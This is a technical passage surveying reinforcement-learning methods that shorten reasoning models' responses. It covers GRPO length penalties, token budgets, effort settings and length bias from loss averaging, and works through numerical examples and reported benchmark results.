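Even a small length penalty can matter in groups where every answer is right, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, as Arora and Zanette had already explained. If a group contains only $y_1$ and $y_2$, their penalty gives rewards of 0.95 and 0.85 at $\alpha = 0.2$, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +1 and −1. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the rewards differ by less than 0.005, but the advantages are the same. When Arora and Zanette tried this division, responses shortened very fast and accuracy fell sharply. They left it out and subtracted the average reward of the other responses instead, which keeps the advantages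 proportional to $\alpha$.

Xiang and colleagues trained with GRPO, which usually divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If they kept this division, the solve rate has no effect when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, which is where it should matter most. With 16 attempts per question, the per-token penalty is 16 times as large in an all-correct group as in an all-wrong one. The division removes this factor, so the same set of lengths produces the same advantages in both, and the shortest wrong answer to an unsolved question gets a large positive advantage. This reading fits their own test, in which cutting the penalty coefficient $c$ tenfold in one setup made responses only 9% to 57% longer, depending on the benchmark.

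Nevertheless, ALP shortened responses a great deal. The starting model was DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small open model for mathematics.

| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 2,326 | 646 | 81 | 80 |
| OlympiadBench | 3,309 | 2,107 | 47 | 51 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 3,906 | 2,254 | 22 | 24 |

These tests stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, which favours a model trained to be brief. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens on the AIME, so many of its attempts must have been cut off. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, gave the same original model a limit of 32,768 tokens on the 2024 AIME, where it averaged 9,588 tokens and scored 40.3%. Xiang and colleagues' table is good evidence that ALP helps under a tight token limit, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose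 under a looser one.

The table also doesn't show that weighting by difficulty was necessary. Xiang and colleagues divided the average length on the hardest 30% of problems by the average on the easiest 30%. The ratio was 2.41 for DeepScaleR, 5.35 after ALP, and 4.57 for a model trained with Arora and Zanette's penalty, which contains no measure of difficulty. This may be partly because a penalty applied only to correct responses already depends on the solve rate. If the model solves a question one time in ten, nine in ten of its responses receive no penalty. The comparison is loose because the two penalised models had different starting points and training data, but it suggests that a simpler rule can produce most of the adaptation.

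### Penalising only easy questions

Mu and colleagues use solve rate as a switch. Their relative length reward applies only if the share of correct responses reaches a threshold, and then only to the correct ones. In its intended direction, the term they add is

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{m - |y_i|}{d},\ \text{lower bound},\ \text{upper bound}\right),$$

where $m$ is the mean length of the correct responses and $d$ sets the scale. (The printed formula has the two lengths the other way round, which would reward longer answers unless $d$ were negative, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) This term keeps the size of the saving, unlike Arora and Zanette's. If $d$ were 10,000 and the running group counted as easy, $y_1$ would earn 1.1 and $y_2$ would earn 0.9. With a threshold above 50%, both would earn 1.

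The length term was added partly to avoid wasting training data. A reward based only on correctness gives a training signal only when the sampled answers to a question include both right and wrong ones. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question in DeepScaleR-40K, a common training set, and only 46.9% of the questions produced such a mixture. The length term also gives a signal when every answer is right.

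When DeepScaleR-1.5B was trained with a limit of 8,192 tokens, its responses became 5.6% shorter without the length reward and 25.8% shorter with it. The tests covered four mathematics benchmarks and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response. With a training limit of 4,096 tokens, the reductions were 7.6% and 20.1%, and combining this limit with the length reward lowered average accuracy from 62.8% to 60.8%. Most of that loss came from the easier benchmarks. On MATH-500, responses shrank by 39.6% and accuracy fell by 3.7 points, while on the 2024 AIME, responses shrank by 11.1% and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Sparing hard questions therefore seems to work as intended, but a question that the model usually solves may still need some of the tokens that the penalty removes.

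According to Zhu and Li, a method called Short-RL switches off its length penalty if accuracy across the whole training batch drops.

The table below shows the two correct responses' scores under each penalty. For comparison, the last two columns show GRPO advantages computed over the whole group, although not every developer used them.

| Length term | Reward for $y_1$ | Reward for $y_2$ | Advantage of $y_1$ | Advantage of $y_2$ |
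|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price, 0.0001 per token | 0.90 | 0.70 | +1.09 | +0.80 |
| Kimi k1.5, weight 1 | 1.50 | 1.21 | +1.14 | +0.80 |
| Arora and Zanette, strength 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +1.10 | +0.89 |
| ALP, price $10^{-7}$ | 0.99995 | 0.99985 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Relative length reward, scale 10,000 | 1.10 | 0.90 | +1.19 | +0.79 |

Both correct responses keep a positive advantage under every rule because half of the group failed. The longer one becomes less likely only if most of the other responses in its group are also correct.

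### When solve rate misjudges difficulty

A solve rate estimated from a few attempts is noisy. If a model's true chance on a question is 50%, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points with 16 attempts and 25 with the four attempts in the running example. This noise should average out over many questions. Guessing and truncation are more serious because each pushes the estimate in a consistent direction.

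Lucky guesses raise the solve rate, so ALP can treat a question as easier than it is. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that can only guess is still right about a quarter of the time. With 16 attempts, ALP would penalise each token at four times the minimum rate, whereas an equally hard question with a free-form answer would get the minimum. The higher rate would discourage reasoning that the model has yet to learn, while the lucky guesses can be very short and so lose little reward. Guessing rarely succeeds on the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

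A length limit can make ALP penalise length less when overthinking causes the failures. If the model finds the answer early in all 16 attempts at a question but keeps checking until the limit in 12 of them, the measured solve rate is 25% instead of 100%, so ALP cuts the penalty per token to a quarter.

Chang and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 a limit of 8,192 tokens and examined the responses that never finished thinking. The reasoning already contained the correct answer in 23.2% of these responses, averaged over four sets of problems, and in 41% of those on problems from the AMC, an American school competition. Across the four sets, an average of 60.9% of the reasoning in such responses came after the correct answer. If training scores truncated responses as wrong, the correctness reward still discourages them. If it masks them instead, neither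 the correctness reward nor the length reward does.

A question may be hard because it needs a long derivation or because the model lacks some piece of knowledge, and even an accurate solve rate doesn't distinguish the two. ALP lowers the per-token penalty in both cases, though the extra tokens are probably wasted when the model lacks the knowledge.

### Penalising only the surplus text

All of these penalties depend on total response length, so they apply equally to the derivation in $y_2$ and to the 1,800 tokens of checking that may follow it. More recent methods try to identify the surplus part. *TRiMS* (2026) describes LC-R1, an early example from 2025, as combining an ordinary length penalty with a reward for removing ineffective segments.

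Chang and colleagues' anchor-based process reward looks for the sentence in which the model's final answer first appears. Everything from there to the end of the thinking counts as the tail, with length $T_i$, and the reward is

$$R_i\,(1 - c\,T_i).$$

At their penalty of 0.0002 per tail token, $y_2$, with its tail of 1,800 tokens, earns $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. If $y_1$ stopped as soon as it had its answer, it earns 1. A response that takes 3,000 tokens to derive its answer and then stops also loses nothing. But the formula has no minimum reward. Chang and colleagues raised the penalty to 0.0005 for their larger model, and at that rate a correct response with a tail of more than 2,000 tokens earns less than a wrong one.

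Chang and colleagues trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. Average length fell by 52.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 56.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. They report relative accuracy gains of 16.3% and 11.5%, or about 7 and 6 percentage points. Much of this improvement probably comes from finishing more responses within the tests' 8,192-token limit. The smaller original model had left 351 of its 480 AIME responses unfinished. On MATH500, where it usually finished, its accuracy went from 85.1% to 84.7% after training.

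The reward seems to reduce the part it targets. After training, the tail made up 14.2% of the smaller model's thinking, compared with 20% to 28% in five other models trained for brevity. Chang and colleagues measured the tail with the same rule that defined the penalty, so the comparison may favour their model somewhat.

It is less clear whether locating the tail gives a better trade-off between accuracy and length. The same comparison includes DLER, a 2025 model that Chang and colleagues list among those trained with a fixed truncation length. At the smaller model size, DLER averages 54.9% accuracy with about 2,500 tokens, while the anchor-based model averages 52.0% with about 2,450. The larger models show the same pattern. Training budgets and methods differed, so this doesn't rule out a benefit from targeting the tail, but a method that ignores the structure of the response can evidently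 do at least as well.

This may be because the anchor-based reward is still a single number per response, so GRPO gives the derivation and the tail the same advantage. The model can learn which part to cut only when GRPO compares many responses with long and short tails.

DECS, another 2026 method, applies the penalty to individual tokens. Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, describe it and build on it. DECS distinguishes the reasoning needed to reach the answer from what follows. In their version, the necessary tokens of a correct response get a reward of 1.1, and tokens in the surplus stretch get

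$$1 + 0.1\left(1 - \frac{|y_i|}{H}\right),$$

where $H$ is roughly the longest length the reward function allows for. If $H$ is 8,000, the surplus tokens of $y_2$ get about 1.06. The useful part of the response keeps its full reward however long the checking goes on.

Chen and colleagues then adjust this deduction by the kind of text. A small classifier labels each chunk as reasoning, execution of a calculation, or revision. The deduction is 10% smaller for chunks of pure reasoning and 10% larger for chunks that exactly repeat an earlier sentence. They compared this method with their reproduction of DECS, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,379 questions from five mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond. Average length fell 3.1%, from 7,188 tokens with DECS to 6,963, and accuracy was 62.07% in both cases. Because DECS already penalised surplus tokens, the comparison measures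 only the benefit of sorting them more finely, which appears small.

The answer's first appearance is a convenient boundary, but useless steps can also come before it. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) introduces SWAP, which measures each step's information gain, or how far the step advances the model towards its final answer. In a random sample of 50,000 reasoning steps, many of the original model's steps had a gain near or below zero. After training with SWAP, the distribution shifted towards positive gains. This is evidence that the penalty removes low-value steps in particular, which a penalty on total length wouldn't guarantee. But a step with no measurable gain can still be worth taking, since a check that confirms a correct result doesn't change the answer.

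## How can a model be trained to follow a token budget?

With an efficiency penalty, the trainer sets the tradeoff between accuracy and response length once for all users. A user who wants a quick estimate has no reliable way to ask for less reasoning than one who wants a careful proof. A token budget lets users set part of this tradeoff in the prompt, because training teaches the model to adjust its response length according to the budget stated there.

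### Rewarding an exact length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added the instruction "Think for n tokens" to each training question, with $n$ drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Response $i$ then earned

$$R_i - \alpha\,\big|\,n - |y_i|\,\big|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003,$$

where $R_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, whether it is too long or too short. At about 3,333 tokens off target it earns 0, no more than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length.

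Applied to the running group, this reward ranks the two correct responses differently depending on the number in the prompt.

| Response | Reward, $n$ = 1,000 | Advantage | Reward, $n$ = 3,000 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$, correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.0 | +1.07 | 0.4 | +0.54 |
| $y_2$, correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.4 | +0.56 | 1.0 | +1.18 |
| $y_3$, wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.3 | −0.04 | −0.3 | −0.22 |
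| $y_4$, truncated, 8,000 tokens | −2.1 | −1.59 | −1.5 | −1.51 |

With a target of 3,000, $y_2$ scores highest although $y_1$ got the same answer with a third of the tokens. The reward therefore encourages padding whenever the target is longer than the question requires. Aggarwal and Welleck intended this, since they wanted the model to match the requested length.

The penalty also applies to wrong answers, so the model is trained to hit the target even on questions it can't solve. A fixed penalty per token would train it to stop early on those questions, whereas a target of 3,500 tokens trains it to continue.

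### From a target to a maximum

Most users don't need exactly 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but they may want to spend no more than that. For this case Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version with the reward

$$R_i \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n - |y_i|) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

The paper gives the value of $\alpha$ only for the first formula. If $\alpha$ is the same here, a correct answer of exactly $n$ tokens earns 0.5, and one that is 1,000 tokens shorter earns 0.8. The reward reaches 1 at about 1,667 tokens under the maximum and 0 at about 1,667 tokens over it. Wrong answers earn 0 at any length, so this is a correct-only penalty. With a maximum of 2,000 tokens, $y_1$ would earn 0.8 and $y_2$ would earn 0.2.

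With the offset of 0.5, a correct answer that slightly exceeds the maximum still earns more than a wrong one. A hard cutoff would also have given no training signal for groups in which every response ran over, because all of them would earn 0.

Under this design, the model can still exceed the maximum. Suppose it has reached its budget with a 30% chance of being right, and another 100 tokens would lower the reward for a correct answer from 0.50 to 0.47. If those tokens also raised the chance to 33%, the expected reward would rise from 0.150 to 0.155, so training would favour exceeding the budget. If the model already had a 95% chance of being right, using another 100 tokens or more would lower the expected reward, even if they made a correct answer certain. Training therefore encourages the model to exceed the budget on hard questions in particular, and a user with a strict limit still needs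 software that enforces it.

The exact reward trains the model to match the requested token count, while the maximum reward trains it to save tokens relative to that count. The maximum reward stops increasing once an answer is short enough. With a maximum of 4,000 tokens, for example, correct answers of 500 and 2,300 tokens earn the same reward.

### How well the model obeyed

Aggarwal and Welleck trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model that several of the penalty studies also used. They ran 700 steps with the exact reward and then another 120 with the maximum reward, with a length limit of about 4,000 tokens. In tests, they raised the limit to about 8,000 tokens and requested lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600.

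On mathematics, the average length was within about 3% of the requested length. It was 21% off on general reasoning questions and 41% off on general knowledge, where long reasoning has little use. The 3% figure somewhat understates the error because it compares the target with the average length over many responses, so overruns and shortfalls cancel out. The root-mean-square error, in which they can't cancel, was 18% on mathematics, or about 180 tokens for a request of 1,000. Another 500 steps of training cut this error to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at the larger budgets, probably because the model had less freedom to exceed the budget when a problem needed it.

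To compare accuracy, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the same starting model with the same length limit but no length instruction. On average, the exact version scored about 1 point lower than this control, and the maximum version matched it. Both lost more accuracy on the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME, the control scored 32.1%, the exact version 24.8% and the maximum version 27.3%.

One of the paper's examples shows how a small budget can lead to a wrong answer. The problem is to find the largest real part of an expression in complex numbers, and the last step is to add 104,976 and 186,624 and take the square root. With 512 tokens, the model got 391,600 for the sum and gave a wrong answer. With 3,600 tokens, it got 291,600 and correctly answered 540. Words associated with self-correction and checking were about twice as frequent in responses of 4,096 tokens as in responses of 512.

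### Budget forcing, the alternative without training

Developers can also impose a budget while the model is running. A 2025 project called s1 introduced a way to do this called budget forcing. If the reasoning reaches the budget, the software stops it and adds a phrase such as "Final Answer" to make the model answer. If the model starts to end its reasoning too early, the software adds "Wait" and the model continues.

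Stopping the model at the budget controls length well, but the model doesn't plan for the cut. If $y_2$ needs 1,200 tokens to reach its answer and the software stops it at 1,000, the model has to guess from an unfinished derivation. A model that had learned to follow the budget could have taken a shorter route from the start.

Aggarwal and Welleck report that, at budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, their models were more than twice as accurate as budget forcing, a lead of 20 to 25 percentage points. The lead shrinks at larger budgets because budget forcing gains accuracy faster as length increases.

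Some of the 20-to-25-point difference may come from training with short responses rather than from learning to follow a token budget. Aggarwal and Welleck applied budget forcing to the original DeepScaleR-1.5B, whose earlier training allowed up to 24,000 tokens, while their own models had trained for hundreds of steps with short responses. Applying budget forcing to the control model would have shown how much that training contributed.

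Evidence also suggests that much of the accuracy lost under budget forcing comes from cutting responses off abruptly. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to estimate, at every token, how much text remains, and used its estimates to steer the main model towards tokens that lead to shorter continuations. On grade-school problems with about 200 tokens per response, this kept accuracy at about 63%, compared with 6% for a hard token budget. The main model needed no retraining, although the second model adds computation at every step. So, at least on easy problems, training a model to follow a budget isn't the only way to avoid these losses.

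### Token budgets in a released model

The South Korean company NAVER used both of L1's rewards in a commercial model. *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes a separate length-control stage after the main reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. NAVER appended "Think for maximum N tokens" to the questions and drew $N$ from five values: 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. It expected the model to learn a few fixed values faster than L1's continuous range. The model trained for about 300 steps with the exact reward to learn length control, then for about 100 with the maximum reward to shorten its reasoning where possible.

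In the first of these phases, the prompt states a maximum length, but the reward penalises stopping short of it. The last 100 steps presumably corrected most of this mismatch.

The wider range also makes L1's penalty rate unusable. At 0.0003 per token, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens to a prompt with a budget of 16,384 would earn about −3, while a wrong answer of the requested length would earn 0. The model would have learned to prioritize matching the requested length over answering correctly. NAVER must have lowered the rate or scaled the distance by the budget, but its account of this stage doesn't include the value.

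Another way to cover a wide range is to introduce the budgets one at a time. *BudgetThinker* (2025) adds a length reward to the usual rewards for correctness and format, and trains the model on one budget per stage. A final stage draws at random from all the earlier budgets, so that the model can still follow each one.

### Training an effort setting

Few people know how many tokens their question needs, so commercial models usually let users choose a named effort level instead of a token count. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI's reasoning models take settings from "none" to "max", and Anthropic's Claude takes "low" to "max". Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 offer "low", "high" and "max" and default to "max", so a user who doesn't change the setting gets the longest reasoning.

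*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the model of that name, explains in unusual detail how to train such a setting. The model's predecessor had three modes, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The new model takes an effort value $b$ from 1 to 100. A line in the system prompt gives the value and explains that higher values call for more thorough reasoning. The prompt does not mention a number of tokens.

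For each training question, DeepSeek samples several responses at each of a few effort levels. A response with $\ell$ reasoning tokens has its reward reduced by

$$\min\left\{C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}\right\}, \qquad k(b) = k_0 \exp\left(-\frac{b - b_{\min}}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $L_{\text{norm}}$ is a reference length, $C_{\max}$ caps the deduction, and $k_0$ is the penalty rate at the lowest trained effort, $b_{\min}$. The rate falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) each time effort rises by $\tau$ points. In effect, the user sets the penalty per token by choosing an effort level, and the model determines how many tokens to use.

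DeepSeek compares each response only with other responses to the same question at the same effort level. Otherwise, low-effort responses would score lower than high-effort ones, which are penalized less per token and are correct more often.

It describes computing advantages by subtracting the mean reward of this subgroup and doesn't mention dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing would cancel $k(b)$ whenever every response in a subgroup is correct, just as it would cancel ALP's solve rate, so the setting would not affect what the model learns from easy questions.

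**Why the penalty decays exponentially.** DeepSeek's appendix gives a short argument for the schedule. Let $p(\ell)$ be the chance of solving a given question after $\ell$ reasoning tokens. Below the cap, the best length is the one that maximises

$$p(\ell) - k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L_{\text{norm}}}.$$

At that length $\ell^*$, one more token adds exactly as much to the chance of success as it costs, so

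$$p'(\ell^*) = \frac{k(b)}{L_{\text{norm}}}.$$

DeepSeek then assumes that the benefit of another token shrinks exponentially, $p'(\ell) \approx a\,e^{-\ell/s}$, where $a$ and $s$ depend on the question. Substituting this and the formula for $k(b)$, and taking logarithms, gives

$$\ell^*(b) \approx s\,\log\frac{a\,L_{\text{norm}}}{k_0} + \frac{s}{\tau}\,(b - b_{\min}).$$

The preferred length increases linearly with the effort value because the two exponentials cancel. For a question with $s$ = 4,000 tokens and $\tau$ = 25, each step from effort 25 to 50, 75 and 100 adds 4,000 tokens. If the penalty rate instead fell in equal steps to the same final value, the three steps would add about 1,500, 2,500 and 8,000 tokens, so about two-thirds of the increase would come from the last step.

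Unlike L1's exact target, a per-token penalty adapts to the difficulty of the question. In the formula, $s$ is larger for a question on which extra reasoning stays useful for longer, so the same effort setting produces a longer response.

The argument needs several assumptions, most of which DeepSeek states. One is that the best length is above zero and below the cap. But if the model gains nothing on a problem until it has worked through a long derivation, the benefit of each additional token rises before it falls, and with a high enough penalty per token the best choice may be not to try. Past the cap, further tokens add no penalty. A response reaches the cap when its length is $C_{\max}L_{\text{norm}}/k(b)$, which is shortest at low effort, where the penalty per token is highest. Once a low-effort response to a hard question has run long, the penalty may therefore no longer favor stopping.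 How often this happens depends on the constants, which DeepSeek's description of the method doesn't give.

### What the effort curves look like

DeepSeek measured length and accuracy at effort values from 25 to 100. On eight reasoning benchmarks, the average response length grew by a factor of 2.0 to 3.1 over that range, and accuracy never fell. Length rose from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens on the 2026 AIME, and from 29,100 to 86,100 on MathArena Apex, a much harder set of competition problems. Each point of effort added an average of about 90 tokens on AIME and 760 on Apex. The derivation predicts this kind of difference between easier and harder questions.

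The accuracy gains varied widely across the eight benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 40.3 points on MathArena Apex, from 25.3% to 65.6%, but by only 1.3 points on GPQA-Diamond. MathArena Apex alone accounts for more than half of the improvement in average accuracy.

Output length seems to rise slowly over most of the effort scale and steeply near the top, rather than in the predicted straight line. DeepSeek reports that settings of 60 to 80 recover most of the maximum accuracy with less than half of the maximum tokens. If length grew in a straight line and ended 2.5 times longer, roughly the average increase, effort 60 would already use 68% of the maximum tokens and effort 80 would use 84%. For agents, which work on a task over many turns, the final step to 100 made the output 1.6 to 1.8 times longer for very little extra accuracy.

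One possible reason is that the benefit of extra tokens falls more slowly than DeepSeek assumes. If the benefit fell as a power of length, the same penalty schedule would make the preferred length grow exponentially with effort. DeepSeek also warns in the appendix that measured lengths need not be linear, because the instruction's wording can also change how the model approaches a problem.

DeepSeek tested agents on two software benchmarks, each with three scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its turns. Output grew with effort in all six combinations, but in most of them accuracy plateaued and dipped at intermediate settings. The main text of *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the gain on software engineering tasks as steady, but the separate curves are a better guide. Users of the public service can set effort to "low" (50 on the scale), "high" (75) or "max" (100).

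These results show that one model can learn a usable effort setting. They don't test the exponential schedule, which would require training a second model with a different schedule.

A per-token penalty can fail to produce a usable setting. *e1* (2025) presents an effort setting whose reward depends on statistics of the model's own responses, and compares it with a plain length penalty. With a penalty of 0.0001, changing the effort value had no effect on length or accuracy. With 0.001, it had some effect, but only within a narrow range, and responses shrank to under 2,000 tokens on every dataset. Because a workable scale seems easy to miss, DeepSeek's method is harder to copy without the constants missing from its account.

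### Who should choose the budget?

Users know what a correct answer is worth to them and how long they can wait, but usually not how much reasoning a question needs, so a fixed token budget can be far too low or far too high. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of models must coordinate with limited communication, tested Qwen-3.8-Flash with three thinking budgets. The model succeeded in 20.4% of episodes without thinking, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens, and 59.7% without a cap, so the cap cut the success rate by about half.

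A cap can also have no effect because the model rarely reaches it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote robot control programs with a thinking budget of either 4,000 or 32,000 tokens per request, and the sessions under the two budgets were indistinguishable. The model used a median of about 400 thinking tokens per turn under both budgets, so even the smaller one seldom limited it, although a typical session added up to more than 15,000 thinking tokens.

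*Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) describes a token budget that changes with the training step. The prompt asks for exactly that many tokens, and the length reward is highest at the budget, falls on either side of it and is zero beyond twice the budget. This lets the trainer reduce the budget as the model improves, but at any given step an easy question and a hard one get the same budget. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026), which describes a robot-control model, reports that a single budget of 4,000 tokens clearly hurt complex reasoning, that 16,000 worked better, and that a much larger one would have made the length reward ineffective.

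Making a budget rule stricter gradually doesn't necessarily prevent a loss of accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) tested budget rewards on arithmetic puzzles. One variant narrowed the tolerance from 600 tokens to 100 over the first 1,000 steps so that the model could learn the task first, but accuracy still stayed below the level reached with the original reward.

A sensible approach is for the user to set a length penalty or a maximum length, as with DeepSeek's effort values and L1's maximum version, and for the model to choose the actual length, since it sees the question. Some methods let the model choose the budget as well. In *SelfBudgeter* (2025), the model predicts a token budget before it answers, and the reward favours both smaller predictions and responses whose length matches the prediction. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) uses a prompt instead of a reward to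 have an agent read the task and pick the lowest effort level that it predicts will be enough. Both methods depend on the model's ability to judge a task's difficulty before starting it.

### Learning a target for each question

A trainer can avoid that forecast by learning from earlier attempts. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026), in *HAPO*, keep a record $h$ for every training question, the length of the shortest correct response so far. Each later response to that question gets a length score of

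$$f = \cos\left(\min\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{|y_i|}{h},\ \pi\right)\right),$$

which is positive below the record, 0 at the record and −1 from twice the record onwards. A correct answer earns $1 + f$, but never less than 0.3. A wrong answer earns $f$ if that is negative and 0 otherwise, so a short failed attempt isn't penalised. Until the model has solved a question once, length doesn't count.

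If the record for the question in the running example is 2,000 tokens, $y_1$ gets a reward of 1.71 and $y_2$ gets 0.30. The wrong answer $y_3$ gets 0, and the truncated $y_4$ gets −1. The record then drops to 1,000 tokens, so the next correct response of 1,000 tokens will get only 1.

Huang and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 2,000 questions for five passes. They averaged the results over GSM8K, MATH500 and the 2024 AIME.

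| Starting model | Reduction in length | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49% | 2% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 33% | 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 59% | 2% |

For the first of these models, Huang and colleagues also compared their method with several others, including both versions of L1 and Arora and Zanette's penalty. Theirs used 19% fewer tokens than the strongest competitor at similar accuracy. The comparison put L1 at a disadvantage, though, because they retrained both versions on the same 2,000 questions, far fewer than L1 originally used, and tried only one budget per benchmark for each version.

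The record's contribution is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues argue that a model should get a positive reward if it has become more concise since its last attempt. But they train with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward. If the record is 500 tokens and every response in the group is correct at 400 tokens, each earns about 1.31 and every advantage is zero. The record can affect training only by changing the differences in reward within a group, which it does mainly by treating all correct responses longer than about 1.5 times the record as equally bad.

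Lucky guesses are a further risk because the record never rises. Suppose a 200-token guess is right on a question that normally takes 1,000 tokens. From then on, a full solution earns 0.3 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its expected reward is 0.17 if it is right nine times in ten. Another 200-token guess earns 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, so it does better even if it is right only one time in five. As with ALP, this mainly affects multiple-choice questions. Huang and colleagues mention that the mean or median length could replace the minimum, which would reduce the effect of a single lucky guess.

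The learned targets exist only during training. At test time the model isn't given a target, so it relies on what it has learned about how much reasoning each kind of question needs. Users don't have to choose a budget, but they lose the control that L1 and the effort settings provide.

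## How does the averaging of the loss already change response length?

GRPO's loss depends on response length even without a length penalty or token budget, because the factor $1/|y_i|$ affects how strongly an update reinforces or discourages each token.

### The weight on each token

Immediately after sampling, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Without the KL term, the gradient of GRPO's objective, which is the direction the update follows, is

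$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t}).$$

Each token of response $i$ therefore has weight $\hat{A}_i/|y_i|$, apart from the factor $1/G$ shared by all responses. In the running example, the weights are +1/1,000 for $y_1$, +1/3,000 for $y_2$, −1/2,000 for $y_3$ and −1/8,000 for $y_4$. The update reinforces the tokens of the short correct response three times as strongly as those of the long one. It discourages the tokens of the truncated response a quarter as strongly as those of the short wrong one. Liu and colleagues call this a response-level length bias.

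The token-level loss in *DAPO* sums the terms of all tokens in the group and divides by the number of tokens, here 14,000. Liu and colleagues instead divide by a constant, such as the length limit, in a method they call Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation, but the advantages in the table stay at ±1 so that only the divisor changes.

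| Response | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, DAPO | Weight per token, constant of 8,000 | Share of total weight, GRPO | Share of total weight, DAPO or constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$, correct | +1/1,000 | +1/14,000 | +1/8,000 | 25% | 7% |
| $y_2$, correct | +1/3,000 | +1/14,000 | +1/8,000 | 25% | 21% |
| $y_3$, wrong | −1/2,000 | −1/14,000 | −1/8,000 | 25% | 14% |
| $y_4$, truncated | −1/8,000 | −1/14,000 | −1/8,000 | 25% | 57% |

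GRPO gives every response the same total weight, regardless of its length. With either of the other divisors, every token has the same weight, so the truncated response supplies 57% of the total weight.

Within one group, DAPO's divisor and a constant differ only in scale. Between groups they can differ more. If the responses to another question added up to only 1,400 tokens, DAPO's formula would give each of them ten times the weight of a token in the running group, whereas a constant would weight them equally. (Some descriptions of DAPO, including that of He and colleagues, divide by the tokens of the whole batch, which removes this difference between questions.)

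### What "unbiased" means

Training is supposed to raise the expected reward, which here is simply accuracy. An estimate of the gradient is unbiased if, averaged over many samples, it points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Liu and colleagues start from the standard formula for that direction:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R_i - b)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})\right].$$

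The baseline $b$ can be any number that doesn't depend on the response. Subtracting it reduces noise but leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. This mean includes the response's own reward, but that only scales the average gradient, by a factor of 3/4 in a group of four. The formula doesn't include response length, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the objective shouldn't either.

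With the divisor, the average update follows the gradient of a different objective, which scores each response by its advantage divided by its length. In the running group, $y_1$ scores 0.001, $y_2$ about 0.0003, $y_4$ about −0.0001 and $y_3$ −0.0005. A correctness-only reward scores $y_3$ and $y_4$ equally, but this objective scores $y_4$, which ran into the limit, higher than $y_3$, which stopped with a wrong answer.

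An unbiased update can still change response length if correct and wrong responses differ in length, as they do in the running example. Responses also grew longer under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, possibly because longer reasoning was helping.

### When the two halves of the bias cancel

GRPO's divisor favours short correct responses and long wrong ones, which push response length in opposite directions. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues at Meituan (2026) argue that the bias has little effect in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance.

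A short calculation supports this, up to a point. Suppose the model samples many responses to one question. Let $p$ be the share that are correct, and $p(\ell)$ the share that are correct among responses of length $\ell$. A correct response has an advantage of $(1-p)/\sigma$ and a wrong one $-p/\sigma$, so the average advantage at length $\ell$ is

$$\frac{p(\ell)(1-p) - (1-p(\ell))\,p}{\sigma} = \frac{p(\ell)-p}{\sigma}.$$

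GRPO then divides this by $\ell$. If long and short responses are correct equally often, the result is zero at every length, with or without the divisor. Dividing by $\ell$ reinforces short correct responses more strongly, but it also discourages short wrong ones more strongly, and the two effects cancel.

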